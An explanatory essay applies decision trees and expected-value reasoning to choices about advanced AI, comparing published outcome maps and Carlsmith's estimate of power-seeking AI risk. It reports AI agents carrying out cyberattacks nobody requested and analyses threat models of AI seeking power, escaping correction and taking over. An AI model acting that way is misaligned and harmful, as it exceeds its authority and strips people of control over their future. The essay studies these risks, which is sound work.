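# Weighing rare good outcomes against severe bad ones in decisions about advanced AI

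## The choice and the terms needed to analyse it

Decision analysis is a set of methods for choosing between actions when their results are uncertain. The analyst lists the actions, works out what could follow from each, assigns a probability and a value to every possible result, and compares the actions with all their possible results taken into account. Doctors use it to decide whether to operate, and oil companies to decide where to drill. With advanced AI, the best and worst possible results differ unusually widely in value. The people building these systems talk about curing most diseases, and some of them also talk about human extinction.

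The choice concerns *transformative AI*, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far surpasses people in nearly all domains. By late 2026, public debate had narrowed to roughly four options: build at full speed, pace development, pause it, or ban it.

### The options and who argues for them

The most powerful advocate of developing AI at full speed is the US president, Donald Trump, and his main reason is competition with China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said in September (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). On 29 September he promised never to stifle the technology's growth and said the race would probably have no second place (Mint, *Trump’s AI game plan*). He also doubts the danger. He told a conference by phone that robots taking over the world is "not going to happen". CBS News'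 *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reports his view that a smart president is all the protection the country needs. Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, also thinks people overstate the risks.

Full speed in this sense still allows some checks, provided the companies run them. On 3 December administration officials met six companies that had signed the White House's AI accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed that each company would have an external auditor by the end of December and minimum internal controls by the end of January 2027.

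*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) makes the best-known case for pacing. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that AI had begun to help build its own successors, which engineers call recursive self-improvement, and progress had quickened sharply since the summer. The second was the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

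In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic's steps so far are modest. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and it has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

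Other people in the industry want something similar. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. A person could sign it without yet wanting to use those tools. OpenAI, in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed people and requiring proof of adequate safeguards before developers pass each new capability threshold. Economists have also begun to model such schemes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats pacing as two promises, one capping the danger per month and the other capping the delay.

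A pause goes further because it stops work on more capable systems for a time. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for one on a panel in November. Max Hodak, a brain-implant entrepreneur on the same panel, objected that enforcing a ban on AI training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin (2026) reported in *DealBook AGI panel*. Someone who shared all of Hendrycks's fears could still agree with Hodak, because his objection is about the consequences of stopping. In Congress, Representative Yassamin Ansari wants both a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

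Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two long-standing writers on AI risk, make the fullest proposal for a ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want a worldwide treaty outlawing advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who disagrees with them, notes that their treaty would have no end date, yet they seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay.

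Bostrom (2026) combines options from the list. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he argues that under many assumptions the best course is to move quickly until the capability exists and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

### Choice points, chance points and endings

A decision tree is a diagram of options like these. It begins at a *choice point*, where the tree splits according to what someone decides. The branches then reach *chance points*, where they split again according to how something uncertain turns out, such as whether safety research succeeds or a safeguard holds. The branches finish at *endings*, the final outcomes, each with a probability and a value.

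A decision tree with one choice point and two branches, Build and Hold, is enough to show the difficulty. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration.

| Choice | Ending | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Flourishing | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Build | An ordinary future | 45% | 1 | 0.45 |
| Build | Extinction or permanent loss of control | 34% | 0 | 0 |
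| Build | An ending worse than extinction | 1% | −100 | −1.0 |
| Hold | An ordinary future | 100% | 1 | 1.0 |

An ordinary future, in which the world goes on much as it does now, has a value of 1. Having no future counts as 0, and flourishing counts as 10. The ending at −100 contains so much suffering that having no future would be better; many writers call this an s-risk, short for suffering risk. Both bad endings are forms of *existential catastrophe*, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. The probability of existential catastrophe under Build is 35 percent.

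Each Build probability is *conditional*, meaning it is the chance of an ending given that somebody builds. Under Hold the chance of flourishing is zero, so we can't say how likely flourishing is without specifying the choice. Probabilities later in a branch are also conditional on what happened earlier in it, and multiplying them along the branch gives the probability of the ending. Suppose the first chance point after Build is whether a catastrophe happens, at 35 percent, and the next is what kind. For the ending worse than extinction to have a 1 percent chance under Build, its probability given a catastrophe must be 1 in 35, or about 2.9 percent, since 0.35 × 0.029 ≈ 0.01.

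Headline figures often leave out the conditions they depend on. Common Dreams repeats an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, that there is a 10 to 20 percent chance AI wipes out humanity. People call such an estimate someone's *p(doom)*. Before putting it on a decision tree, an analyst has to know what speed of development, safeguards and time frame it is based on. The estimate also covers only extinction. Someone could give the same figure and think that permanent loss of control, with everyone still alive, is much more likely.

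*Expected value* is the sum, over all the endings of a choice, of probability times value. For Build:

0.20 × 10 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.34 × 0 + 0.01 × (−100) = 2.0 + 0.45 + 0 − 1.0 = 1.45

Hold comes to 1, so Build wins by 0.45.

Build wins even though severe bad endings (35 percent) are much more likely than good ones (20 percent). Many people find this wrong at first sight, but expected value depends on how good or bad each outcome is as well as how likely it is. Flourishing contributes 2.0, twice the total value of Hold. Extinction, set at zero, subtracts nothing, and hurts Build only by using up 34 points of probability that better endings might have had. The 1 percent branch subtracts 1.0, half of what flourishing adds, though it is 34 times less likely than extinction. The probability of catastrophe, which people usually argue about, is therefore of rather little use here without knowing what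 kind of catastrophe it is and what the alternative is worth.

### What the answer rests on

The result in favour of Build depends on the probabilities, the values, and the rule that combines them. A small change in any one of these can reverse it.

If five percentage points of probability move from flourishing to extinction, the expected value of Build falls to 0.95, just below Hold. If the probabilities stay the same but flourishing is worth five ordinary futures instead of ten, it falls to 0.45. The choice depends just as much on the decision rule. Expected value is the average result over many repetitions of a gamble, and humanity would take this gamble once. Someone who prefers a safe option to a gamble with a somewhat higher average is *risk averse*, and could accept every number in the table and still choose Hold. A person who picks whichever option has the least bad worst ending would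 also choose Hold, even if the chance of the worst ending were one in a million.

Public statements about AI are easier to compare once we identify which input each one concerns. Trump's remark about the robots is a claim about a probability. OpenAI's post says the company would "rather never build superintelligence" than have people lose charge of what happens to them in order to get it. Taken literally, this compares two certainties, never building and losing control, though it sounds like a claim about the rule. The worked tree already ranks the two outcomes this way, since an ordinary future counts for 1 and loss of control for 0. The sentence doesn't specify how large a *chance* of losing control would be acceptable, which is where advocates of pacing and advocates of a ban disagree.

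Amodei has a deeper objection to this setup. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people train, inspect and restrain the systems. He is right that a tree with a single Build branch hides this, but adding more branches fixes the problem. Suppose a slower and more careful Build moved five percentage points from extinction to flourishing. It would be worth 2.5 + 0.45 + 0 − 1.0 = 1.95, and pacing would be worthwhile if the delay lost less than the 0.50 gained. How much careful building actually moves the probabilities is an empirical question that the dice objection doesn't settle, and the effect may be small or zero.

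The crudest part of the tree is Hold, which guarantees an ordinary future, as no real policy can. People would still die of disease and old age, other technologies could still cause a catastrophe, and rival countries might build even if one country held. These considerations lower the value of Hold below 1. The chance to build later, perhaps with better safety methods, raises it. The worked tree omits all of these considerations to keep the arithmetic easy to follow, but anyone who uses it to argue for a real policy has to include them.

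### Russian roulette and risky surgery

Two analogies dominate popular argument about the choice, and they differ on this point. The first is Russian roulette, in which a player loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder and pulls the trigger. Bostrom cites Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) and Russell (2024) as likening AI development to it. Bostrom himself compares the choice to that of a patient with advanced heart disease who must decide whether to have a bypass operation. Without it, the patient might live several more months, with a slowly rising daily risk of death. The operation carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health.

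In a hypothetical example, two people face the same one-in-six chance of dying today if they go ahead. The first is healthy, expects to live 40 more years, and is deciding whether to play Russian roulette. Playing leaves him an average of about 33 years, and refusing leaves him 40. The second is a patient who will live half a year without surgery and 20 years if it works. Having the surgery gives an average of nearly 17 years. The risk of going ahead is the same for both, but roulette is a terrible choice and surgery an easy one, because the player who refuses keeps a long life and the patient who refuses soon dies anyway. A big enough prize for surviving might make even roulette worth considering, but the player would still keep everything he already has by refusing.

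Choosing an analogy therefore means taking a position on what happens if nobody builds superintelligence. Bostrom defends his analogy by noting that 170,000 people die every day and that everyone now alive is on course to die within decades, while the danger from other powerful technologies seems likely to grow. In his simplest model, which counts only years of life, developing superintelligence immediately is better than never developing it if the risk of immediate universal death is below about 97 percent.

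The defence works best if the patient is each living person. Bostrom says that the paper takes a *person-affecting* view, which counts only what happens to people who exist anyway. An *impersonal* view also counts people who might come to exist, and on that view the patient is closer to humanity as a whole. The fact that every individual is dying doesn't mean that humanity is. That depends on the chance of extinction from causes other than AI, which nobody knows well. If that chance is low, humanity looks more like the healthy player than the heart patient. Bostrom also accepts that even a patient who needs the operation may do well to wait for a more skilful surgeon.

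The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first described Amodei's proposal as slowing to about 50, but after seeing the 14-day waiting period he revised the figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He advises stopping the car. The metaphor makes a fair point against pacing, since a driver who cannot see the edge may go over it at any speed. But it also assumes, as the roulette metaphor does, that stopping is perfectly safe. Amodei rejects that assumption because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first if the democracies stopped, a concern that has little to do with disease or ageing.

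## Drawing the tree of possible outcomes

The worked tree has four endings under Build because four are enough to show the arithmetic. Anyone drawing a tree for the real decision has to choose the endings, and the questions that lead to them, before putting in any numbers. Several people have published trees of AI's possible futures, and their questions differ so much that the same person could look optimistic on one tree and pessimistic on another without changing their beliefs.

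### How to build a tree

The analyst starts with an event that an observer could recognise and a period in which it might happen. "AI goes badly" is too vague. Herrington (2026), in *We made a map of the doom debate*, describes an online tree in which users set both, for example "existential catastrophe" and "within 30 years". The event and the period together determine how a future is classified. Suppose an AI takes permanent control in 2055 and the last people die in 2060. A tree that covers the 30 years from 2026 would count this future as a catastrophe if the event is permanent loss of control, but as survival if the event is human extinction.

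The branches at each split should be mutually exclusive and exhaustive, so that exactly one of them comes true. Yes-or-no questions guarantee this in principle. In *Stages of Survival*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz uses a few such questions to get five outcomes for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Either the world permanently lacks AGI, or people control it with or without a catastrophe, or AGIs take control with or without a catastrophe. He concedes that people will disagree about where many futures belong, partly because they disagree about what is catastrophic.

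Events with deadlines are harder to make mutually exclusive. A nuclear war in 2030 and an engineered pandemic in 2060 could both happen by 2100, so "nuclear war by 2100" and "pandemic by 2100" can't be branches of the same split. The branches can instead be "nuclear war happens first", "pandemic happens first" and "neither happens by 2100".

The order of the splits greatly affects how hard the probabilities are to judge, though it doesn't change the probability of an ending, since multiplication gives the same product in either order. If the splits follow the order of events, the analyst always judges what happens next, given what has already happened. In reverse, the analyst would have to judge how likely it is that AI ever took control, given that its goals matched ours. A choice point goes before the chance points that the choice influences.

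Deciding where to stop is harder, because each yes-or-no question can double the number of endings. Twenty questions can produce 2²⁰ endings, a little over a million. The *Singularity Possibilities Map*, an interactive quiz about the future of AI, has about 20 questions and 28 endings, so nearly all the combinations of answers must have been merged or dropped. A sensible rule is to stop splitting an outcome once the pieces would have the same value and nobody would act differently if they knew which one was coming.

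### What the published trees split on

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher on AI risk, drew an early tree in 2012 that splits on which transformative event comes first. Its branches are friendly AI, unfriendly AI, whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer), some other doom, and anything else. Muehlhauser also showed how to add an action to the tree. In one version, the chance of each event depends on whether a private funder who cares about safety spends at least $30 billion on brain emulation within 30 years. The diagram mixed the probabilities with and without this funding, and a reader pointed out that each set should add up to 1 separately. This mistake is easy to make when a condition appears only in a label and has no split of its own.

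In *Five Worlds of AI*, the computer scientists Aaronson and Barak (2023) sort possible futures first by how powerful AI becomes and then by how people fare. In AI-Fizzle, progress stalls and AI disappoints much as nuclear power did. If AI matches the industrial revolution in scale but remains a tool, the result is either Futurama, where it mostly helps people, or AI-Dystopia, where it brings surveillance, job losses and riches for a tiny elite. If AI becomes something like a new species that improves itself, the result is Singularia if it treats us well and Paperclipalypse if it wipes us out. Aaronson and Barak deliberately chose extreme cases, and they warn that the real future may mix these worlds or move from one to another.

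*Ranking the endgames of AI development* uses eleven yes-or-no questions to reach twelve endings, ranked from general flourishing down to an AI that deliberately maximises human suffering. The author defines every split, which is the tree's best feature. For instance, superintelligence exists when no person can beat the machine more than half the time at any real-world task that a computer can do. The definitions also make the tree easy to criticise. "Everyone dies" means that the population falls by more than 99.9 percent in the century after an AI takeover, but with today's population, a fall just past that line would leave about 8 million people alive. The author expects the population to keep falling in most such worlds, but the definition doesn't require it.

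The *Map of AI futures* is an interactive flowchart. Its questions lead through intermediate states to endings that its author coloured green (good), yellow (ambiguous) or red (bad). Users set the conditional probability at each question with a slider. They can also click on any point to see what would follow if the world were already there.

Herrington's tree splits first on whether AI makes the chosen event more likely, then on whether most of the danger comes from one AI or many. For a single AI, it splits twice more, on whether the AI has an internal model of the catastrophe and on whether it expects to cause one. Several readers said these splits were irrelevant to forecasting and wanted questions about a treaty or the speed of progress instead. Herrington replied that parts of any shared tree will be meaningless to some people and essential to others. Drawing the splits did help the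 team, which had hardly thought about powerful, well-meaning AIs that cause disaster by mistake until it tried to separate the cases.

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, have the tidiest tree, with four junctions in order:

- With probability p₁, transformative AI arrives within a period that the analyst has to specify.
- If it arrives, AI takes over with probability p₂, meaning that it makes the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere.
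- If it takes over, its goals conflict with long-run human flourishing with probability p₃. This is *misalignment*.
- If its goals are good at first, it fails to stay correctable with probability p₄. A correctable (or *corrigible*) AI revises its goals properly when new facts show that they were flawed.

Multiplying along each path gives five endings. The last column shows what happens if every junction is a coin toss.

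| Ending | Probability | With all four at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No transformative AI, more of the same | 1 − p₁ | 50% |
| Transformative AI without takeover, faster growth | p₁(1 − p₂) | 25% |
| Doom from misaligned AI | p₁p₂p₃ | 12.5% |
| Doom from AI that was aligned but not correctable | p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄ | 6.25% |
| Aligned and correctable AI, enormous abundance | p₁p₂(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄) | 6.25% |

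The two doom rows add up to their formula:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

This can also be written as p₁p₂[1 − (1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)], which makes it clearer that, once AI has taken over, people do well only if its goals are right at the start *and* it can correct them later.

The tree is too harsh in assuming that every takeover by a misaligned AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment. *Ranking the endgames* allows for a takeover that happens to benefit people and for a tyranny that they survive. The tree is also too lenient, because it leaves out existential risks from AI that don't involve a takeover. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that they omit accidents and deliberate misuse, and that the total risk is therefore larger than theirs. There is also some tension between p₄ and the fixed period, because they say that an AI that can't correct its goals eventually leads to doom,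 which may happen after the period has ended.

The figure is called a decision tree, but all its junctions are chance points. To use it for a decision, the analyst has to draw a copy below each option and estimate the four probabilities separately for each one. An effective ban would lower p₁. Slower and more careful development might lower p₃ and, if the period is long, barely change p₁. The analyst can't compare these policies using a single p(doom) at the top of one tree.

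### Scenario sets and single storylines

Many organisations that study the future of AI describe scenarios instead of drawing trees. *The future of AI*, published in 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes five: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. They differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer or many control it. Each has two endings. Plateau, for example, ends either with cheap, useful AI that people trust or with freely available models enabling a wave of cyberattacks.

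To build the set, the Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors and cut them to nine, including whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. It treated each factor as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Its staff then threw out those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten types, and revised these with outside experts.

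Analysts can reasonably leave futures they consider irrelevant out of a scenario set, but not out of a tree. The think tank left out futures in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. If an analyst drops a likely ending from a tree, its probability has to be reassigned to the other endings. For example, deleting the ordinary future from the Build side of the worked tree because it was uninteresting, and scaling up the remaining 55 percent to 100, would raise the probability of catastrophe from 35 to 64 percent.

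The think tank considered assigning probabilities to its scenarios and decided against it, which was probably right for its purpose. A government can check whether a plan would survive all ten endings without knowing how likely any of them is. But if the plan does well in nine and fails horribly in one, whether to abandon it depends on how likely that ending is, which the scenarios don't show.

A single storyline covers even fewer possibilities, but in more detail. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, follows one sequence of events closely, then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. On a tree, this would be one long path with a split near its tip. The writer has to explain how each step leads to the next, which a box labelled "AI takes over" doesn't require. But every added detail makes the story less likely. If each of ten steps has a 90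 percent chance, given the ones before, the whole path has about a 35 percent chance.

A weak step in a story about an AI takeover is a problem for that route, but other routes may lead to the same outcome. Readers often overlook this and dismiss the outcome along with the story. Pessimists make the same mistake with stories in which AI goes well.

### Faults to look for

If endings on the tree overlap, their probabilities add up to too much. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent and the chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI at 20 percent, which add up to 42 percent. However, the breakdown in *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* has 11 percentage points in both categories, so the chance of at least one is 31 percent. Christiano allows for this overlap in his own total, but someone who copied his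 headings onto a tree as separate branches would count the 11 points twice.

An outcome can fit several categories even when every split in the tree is defined. A reader of *Ranking the endgames of AI development* tried to place *Friendship Is Optimal*, a story in which an AI moves humanity into a virtual world of cartoon ponies. He would put it under "AI takeover with positive externalities", but thought it could also count as tyranny, as everyone dying, or as a fate people would prefer death to. The answers to the yes-or-no questions are logically exclusive, but the questions don't help much if people can't agree on whether an uploaded person has died.

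The same tree lists a temporary event as an ending. "Major catastrophe" is a disaster from which the world hasn't recovered its present technology after 100 years. The same reader called it "an event, not a trajectory", and the author accepted that it was an outlier. The tree is meant to look 100 to 200 years ahead or more, so civilisation could recover in year 120, build superintelligence in year 160 and go on to almost any of the other endings. The *Map of AI futures* has the same fault in an ending where humanity gets a second chance at building AGI. Asking "and then what?" of every ending can catch such cases. If the answer is another ending on the same tree, the first is really a chance point and needs its own branches.

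Some bad futures are temporary but last too long to be treated as passing events. A reader of the Christiano graphs imagined an immortal dictator who rules for a thousand years, after which humanity gets another try. This future is neither good nor irreversibly ruined, so a tree with only those two endings has no place for it. The tree needs another branch whose value covers both the thousand years and whatever comes next.

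Paths that rejoin cause a less visible error. In a flowchart, two routes can lead into the same question, which saves space, but then the question has one probability for both. One user of the *Map of AI futures* objected that a workable solution to alignment seemed much more likely after a pause than without one. Suppose the chance is 60 percent after a pause and 20 percent otherwise, and a pause has a 50 percent chance of happening. A user could reasonably give the shared question the average, 40 percent. Now suppose a treaty raises the chance of a pause to 80 percent. The chance of solving alignment should rise to 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 52 percent, but on the flowchart it stays at 40, so the pause appears to do nothing for alignment. Giving each route a separate branch with its own copy of the question fixes this but makes the diagram bigger.

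Lists of possible futures tend to leave out the middling ones because dramatic ones are easier to name. Readers of *Five Worlds of AI* noted that it lacked a civilisation that changes fast in both good and bad ways, and the physicist John Preskill asked where the cyborgs were. Aaronson answered that the cyborg world probably belonged under Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one regards such a life as heaven, hell or neither. That may be the best available answer, but it makes the classification depend on the observer's taste.

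A large middle category can be just as misleading. Another user of the *Map of AI futures* believed there was an 88 percent chance of utopia, but their answers to the map's questions produced about 90 percent for ambiguous endings and 1 percent for good ones. Either the answers were inconsistent or the map had no route to the utopia the user had in mind. The user suspected that some key paths were missing.

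Missing branches are generally hard to notice. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start, and varied which reasons appeared. People were quite insensitive to the omissions. Cars and their faults are familiar, so omissions from a tree about superintelligence are probably harder to notice.

For decisions, the most serious fault is to group worlds by how they turn out, which hides their causes. Aaronson and Barak's Singularia comes about "whether by careful design or just as a byproduct" of the AIs' human origins. These two causes call for opposite policies, because safety research is worth a great deal if design produced the good result and little if human origins were enough. Muehlhauser's friendly and unfriendly AI raise the same problem, since a careless team might get lucky and a careful one might fail. *Ranking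 the endgames* has a similar fault because, to save space, it merges the branches where researchers solve alignment with those where they don't, both where AI takes over and where it doesn't.

Aaronson and Barak discuss policy, but their grouping of outcomes makes it harder to analyze. They suggest that regulation would be unnecessary if we are heading for Singularia, and that anything short of draconian rules might be futile if we are heading for Paperclipalypse. But nobody will know in advance which outcome we are heading for, and regulation may determine it. Two worlds that differ only in one committee's vote could end up in different categories. An analyst who splits the tree first by decisions and causes, and last by how people fare, can track how regulation affects the outcome.

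### Why counting endings proves nothing

Globaia's *How It Could Go* is a chart of 26 possible futures, arranged by how much control people keep and how well they live. According to its caption, the clustering shows that "most scenarios involve surrendering control." But the clustering depends on how Globaia divided up the futures, and someone else could divide them differently.

For example, suppose one person redraws the Build side of the worked tree, splitting extinction or loss of control (34 percent) into three pieces: AI takeover (20 percent), an engineered pandemic (10 percent) and war (4 percent). Another person leaves that ending whole and splits flourishing (20 percent) into four pieces of 5 percent each, according to how people govern themselves. Each piece keeps the value of the ending it came from.

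| Version of Build | Endings | Bad endings | Bad share of list | Probability of catastrophe | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 2 | 50% | 35% | 1.45 |
| Extinction or loss of control in three pieces | 6 | 4 | 67% | 35% | 1.45 |
| Flourishing in four pieces | 7 | 2 | 29% | 35% | 1.45 |

Depending on how the endings are divided, the share of bad ones ranges from 29 to 67 percent, while the probability of catastrophe stays the same. Good endings can be divided as easily as bad ones. On the prediction market *Manifold*, one question about why AI might turn out okay has a long list of lettered reasons, each with its own probability. The share of bad endings can differ from their probability even when every junction is set at 0.5. Two of Growiec and Prettner's five endings, or 40 percent, are doom, but at those odds their combined probability is about 19 percent because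 both lie several splits down the tree.

A better argument relies only partly on counting. Growiec and Prettner write that there is only one way to specify an AI's goals correctly and many ways to get them wrong. That may be true, but there are also many more wrong ways than right ways to assemble a watch, and watchmakers manage because they don't assemble the parts at random. The number of wrong ways matters only together with a claim about how one of the possible ways gets selected. Yudkowsky made such a claim in a comment on *Five Worlds of AI*. He said that among the goals that accidents of training might produce, the ones that leave people living happily are too rare to hit by coincidence. Another commenter thought that most simple, achievable goals wouldn't involve using up the nearby galaxies. They were counting over different sets of goals, and only evidence about how training shapes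 an AI's goals could show which set is relevant.

The way a tree divides outcomes also affects people who know that its endings aren't equally likely. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that people's probability estimates lean towards equal shares for whatever events the analyst lists. They think a typical person starts from equal shares and then adjusts too little. Suppose someone would put catastrophe at 35 percent on reflection, but moves only halfway there from equal shares. This person would answer 42.5 percent on the original worked tree and about 51 percent on the version with six endings, without learning anything new. *Fault Trees* reports a related finding that a branch seemed more important when it appeared as two separate pieces. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of other work on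 the effect, also supports it, though the effect depended more on context than expected.

Subdividing is still useful despite these problems. Merging the worked tree's two bad endings into one "catastrophe" at 35 percent would require an average value of about −2.9, which nobody would guess without first separating extinction from the ending at −100. Merging would also hide the −100 from someone who wanted to avoid the worst case. A simple precaution is to have different people estimate versions of the same tree with some endings split or merged, and compare their total probabilities of catastrophe. If the totals differ consistently between versions, the way the tree was drawn affected the estimates.

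## Putting probabilities on the branches

Every chance point on a tree needs a probability, but there is no record of past superintelligences to estimate it from, so the published numbers are judgements. Splitting a large question into smaller ones makes these judgements easier. Someone may have good reasons to think companies will want AI agents, for example, but no idea how to estimate the chance of human extinction directly. However, multiplying the probabilities along a path compounds any error that runs in the same direction at every step, and people have argued for years about how much this distorts estimates of AI risk.

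### Carlsmith's six premises

The standard example is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he made public in April 2021 while an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems will seek power that nobody meant them to have and humanity will permanently lose control of its future. The systems that worried him outperform the best people at some task that brings power, such as hacking or military strategy. They also make plans and understand what power would let them do. He called them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

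| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
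| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 65 percent in the fourth row, for damage equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas, assumes that the systems exist, people badly want to use them, and the unsafe kind is much easier to make. Without those assumptions, it would look high. The two premises at 40 percent lower the total most. If both were certain, the product would be 32 percent. He gave the third premise only 40 percent because developers can watch an AI and limit what it can do, and they only need it to behave safely in the situations it meets, not to have perfect goals. He gave the fifth the same figure because the world might still recover control after a trillion-dollar disaster.

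Carlsmith treated these numbers as rough. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note saying his overall estimate was above 10 percent, but he didn't say which premises had changed.

Anyone redoing the calculation in 2026 would probably start with the first two rows, because AI agents that plan are now ordinary commercial products. Setting both rows to 100 percent and leaving the others unchanged gives 9.9 percent. But the other rows would probably change too. One reason Carlsmith gave for hope about the third premise was that 50 years is a long time to make progress on safety, and researchers lose most of those years if APS systems arrive early.

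### The objection to long chains

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the typical error of this method the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In the best-known example, from 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to become the Republican nominee. Silver gave him about even odds at each and arrived at a 2 percent chance of winning the nomination, which Trump went on to win.

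Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, made the same complaint about Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain tends to put each step near 50 percent, so a chain of *n* steps comes out near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject. Six steps give about 1.6 percent and three give 12.5 percent. Carlsmith's estimate lies between these, and Soares suspected that the multi-step format had produced it.

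The objection is right about one thing. Conditional probabilities should often rise along a chain, because getting as far as a late stage is evidence about hidden causes. Suppose, in an invented case, that a disaster happens only if three safeguards all fail, and that nobody knows whether AI is hard or easy to control. The two possibilities are equally likely. If AI is hard to control, each safeguard fails with a probability of 90 percent, and if it is easy, each fails with a probability of 10 percent. Taken alone, any one safeguard has a 50 percent chance of failing, and 0.5³ is 12.5 percent. The true chance of disaster is much higher:

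0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%

The correct probabilities of failure along the chain are 50, 82 and 89 percent, because the first failure is strong evidence that AI is hard to control. An analyst who uses 50 percent for all three steps is multiplying unconditional probabilities and mislabeling them as conditional.

Soares seems to have caught himself making a similar mistake. He assigned probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent to the three premises of a shortened version of Carlsmith's argument, for a combined probability of 77 percent. His quick numbers for all six premises gave only 69 percent. He took the gap as a sign that he too had failed to raise the later probabilities enough.

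Carlsmith replied that some claims really are long conjunctions. Breaking a claim into parts and multiplying their probabilities is the right way to assess a prediction that a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thought hidden causes should be made into premises. For the three safeguards, this means splitting first on whether AI is hard to control and then multiplying within each branch, which gives the right 36.5 percent. He also pointed out that any argument of this kind needs the separate claims "AI arrives", "alignment is difficult" and "we fail at it", so three premises is close to the minimum.

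Carlsmith's version with three premises came to 65% × 35% × 20%, or about 4.6 percent, so shortening the chain didn't move his answer towards 12.5 percent. This is only weak evidence against Soares, because Carlsmith had grown used to the six premises and had tried to make the two versions consistent.

Soares also complained that Carlsmith required several things to go wrong for disaster but only one of them to go right for survival. To illustrate the opposite format, he supposed that survival needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a competent research culture. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50, 75 and 60 percent, leaving a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that survival doesn't strictly need all three, since a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem in 15 years. That's true, but disaster doesn't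 strictly need all six of Carlsmith's premises either.

Carlsmith accepted this and called his estimate a lower bound. He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking that didn't fit the premises. His total leaves out disasters in which people misuse AI that works as intended. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat misuse, organisational failure, reckless competition and autonomous misalignment as separate pathways that need different evidence. They object to multiplying capability, autonomy and access in a universal formula, because a human attacker can do great harm with an AI that has very little autonomy. They also point out that blocking one essential step lowers the risk of that pathway but leaves the others open. They give no probability of extinction.

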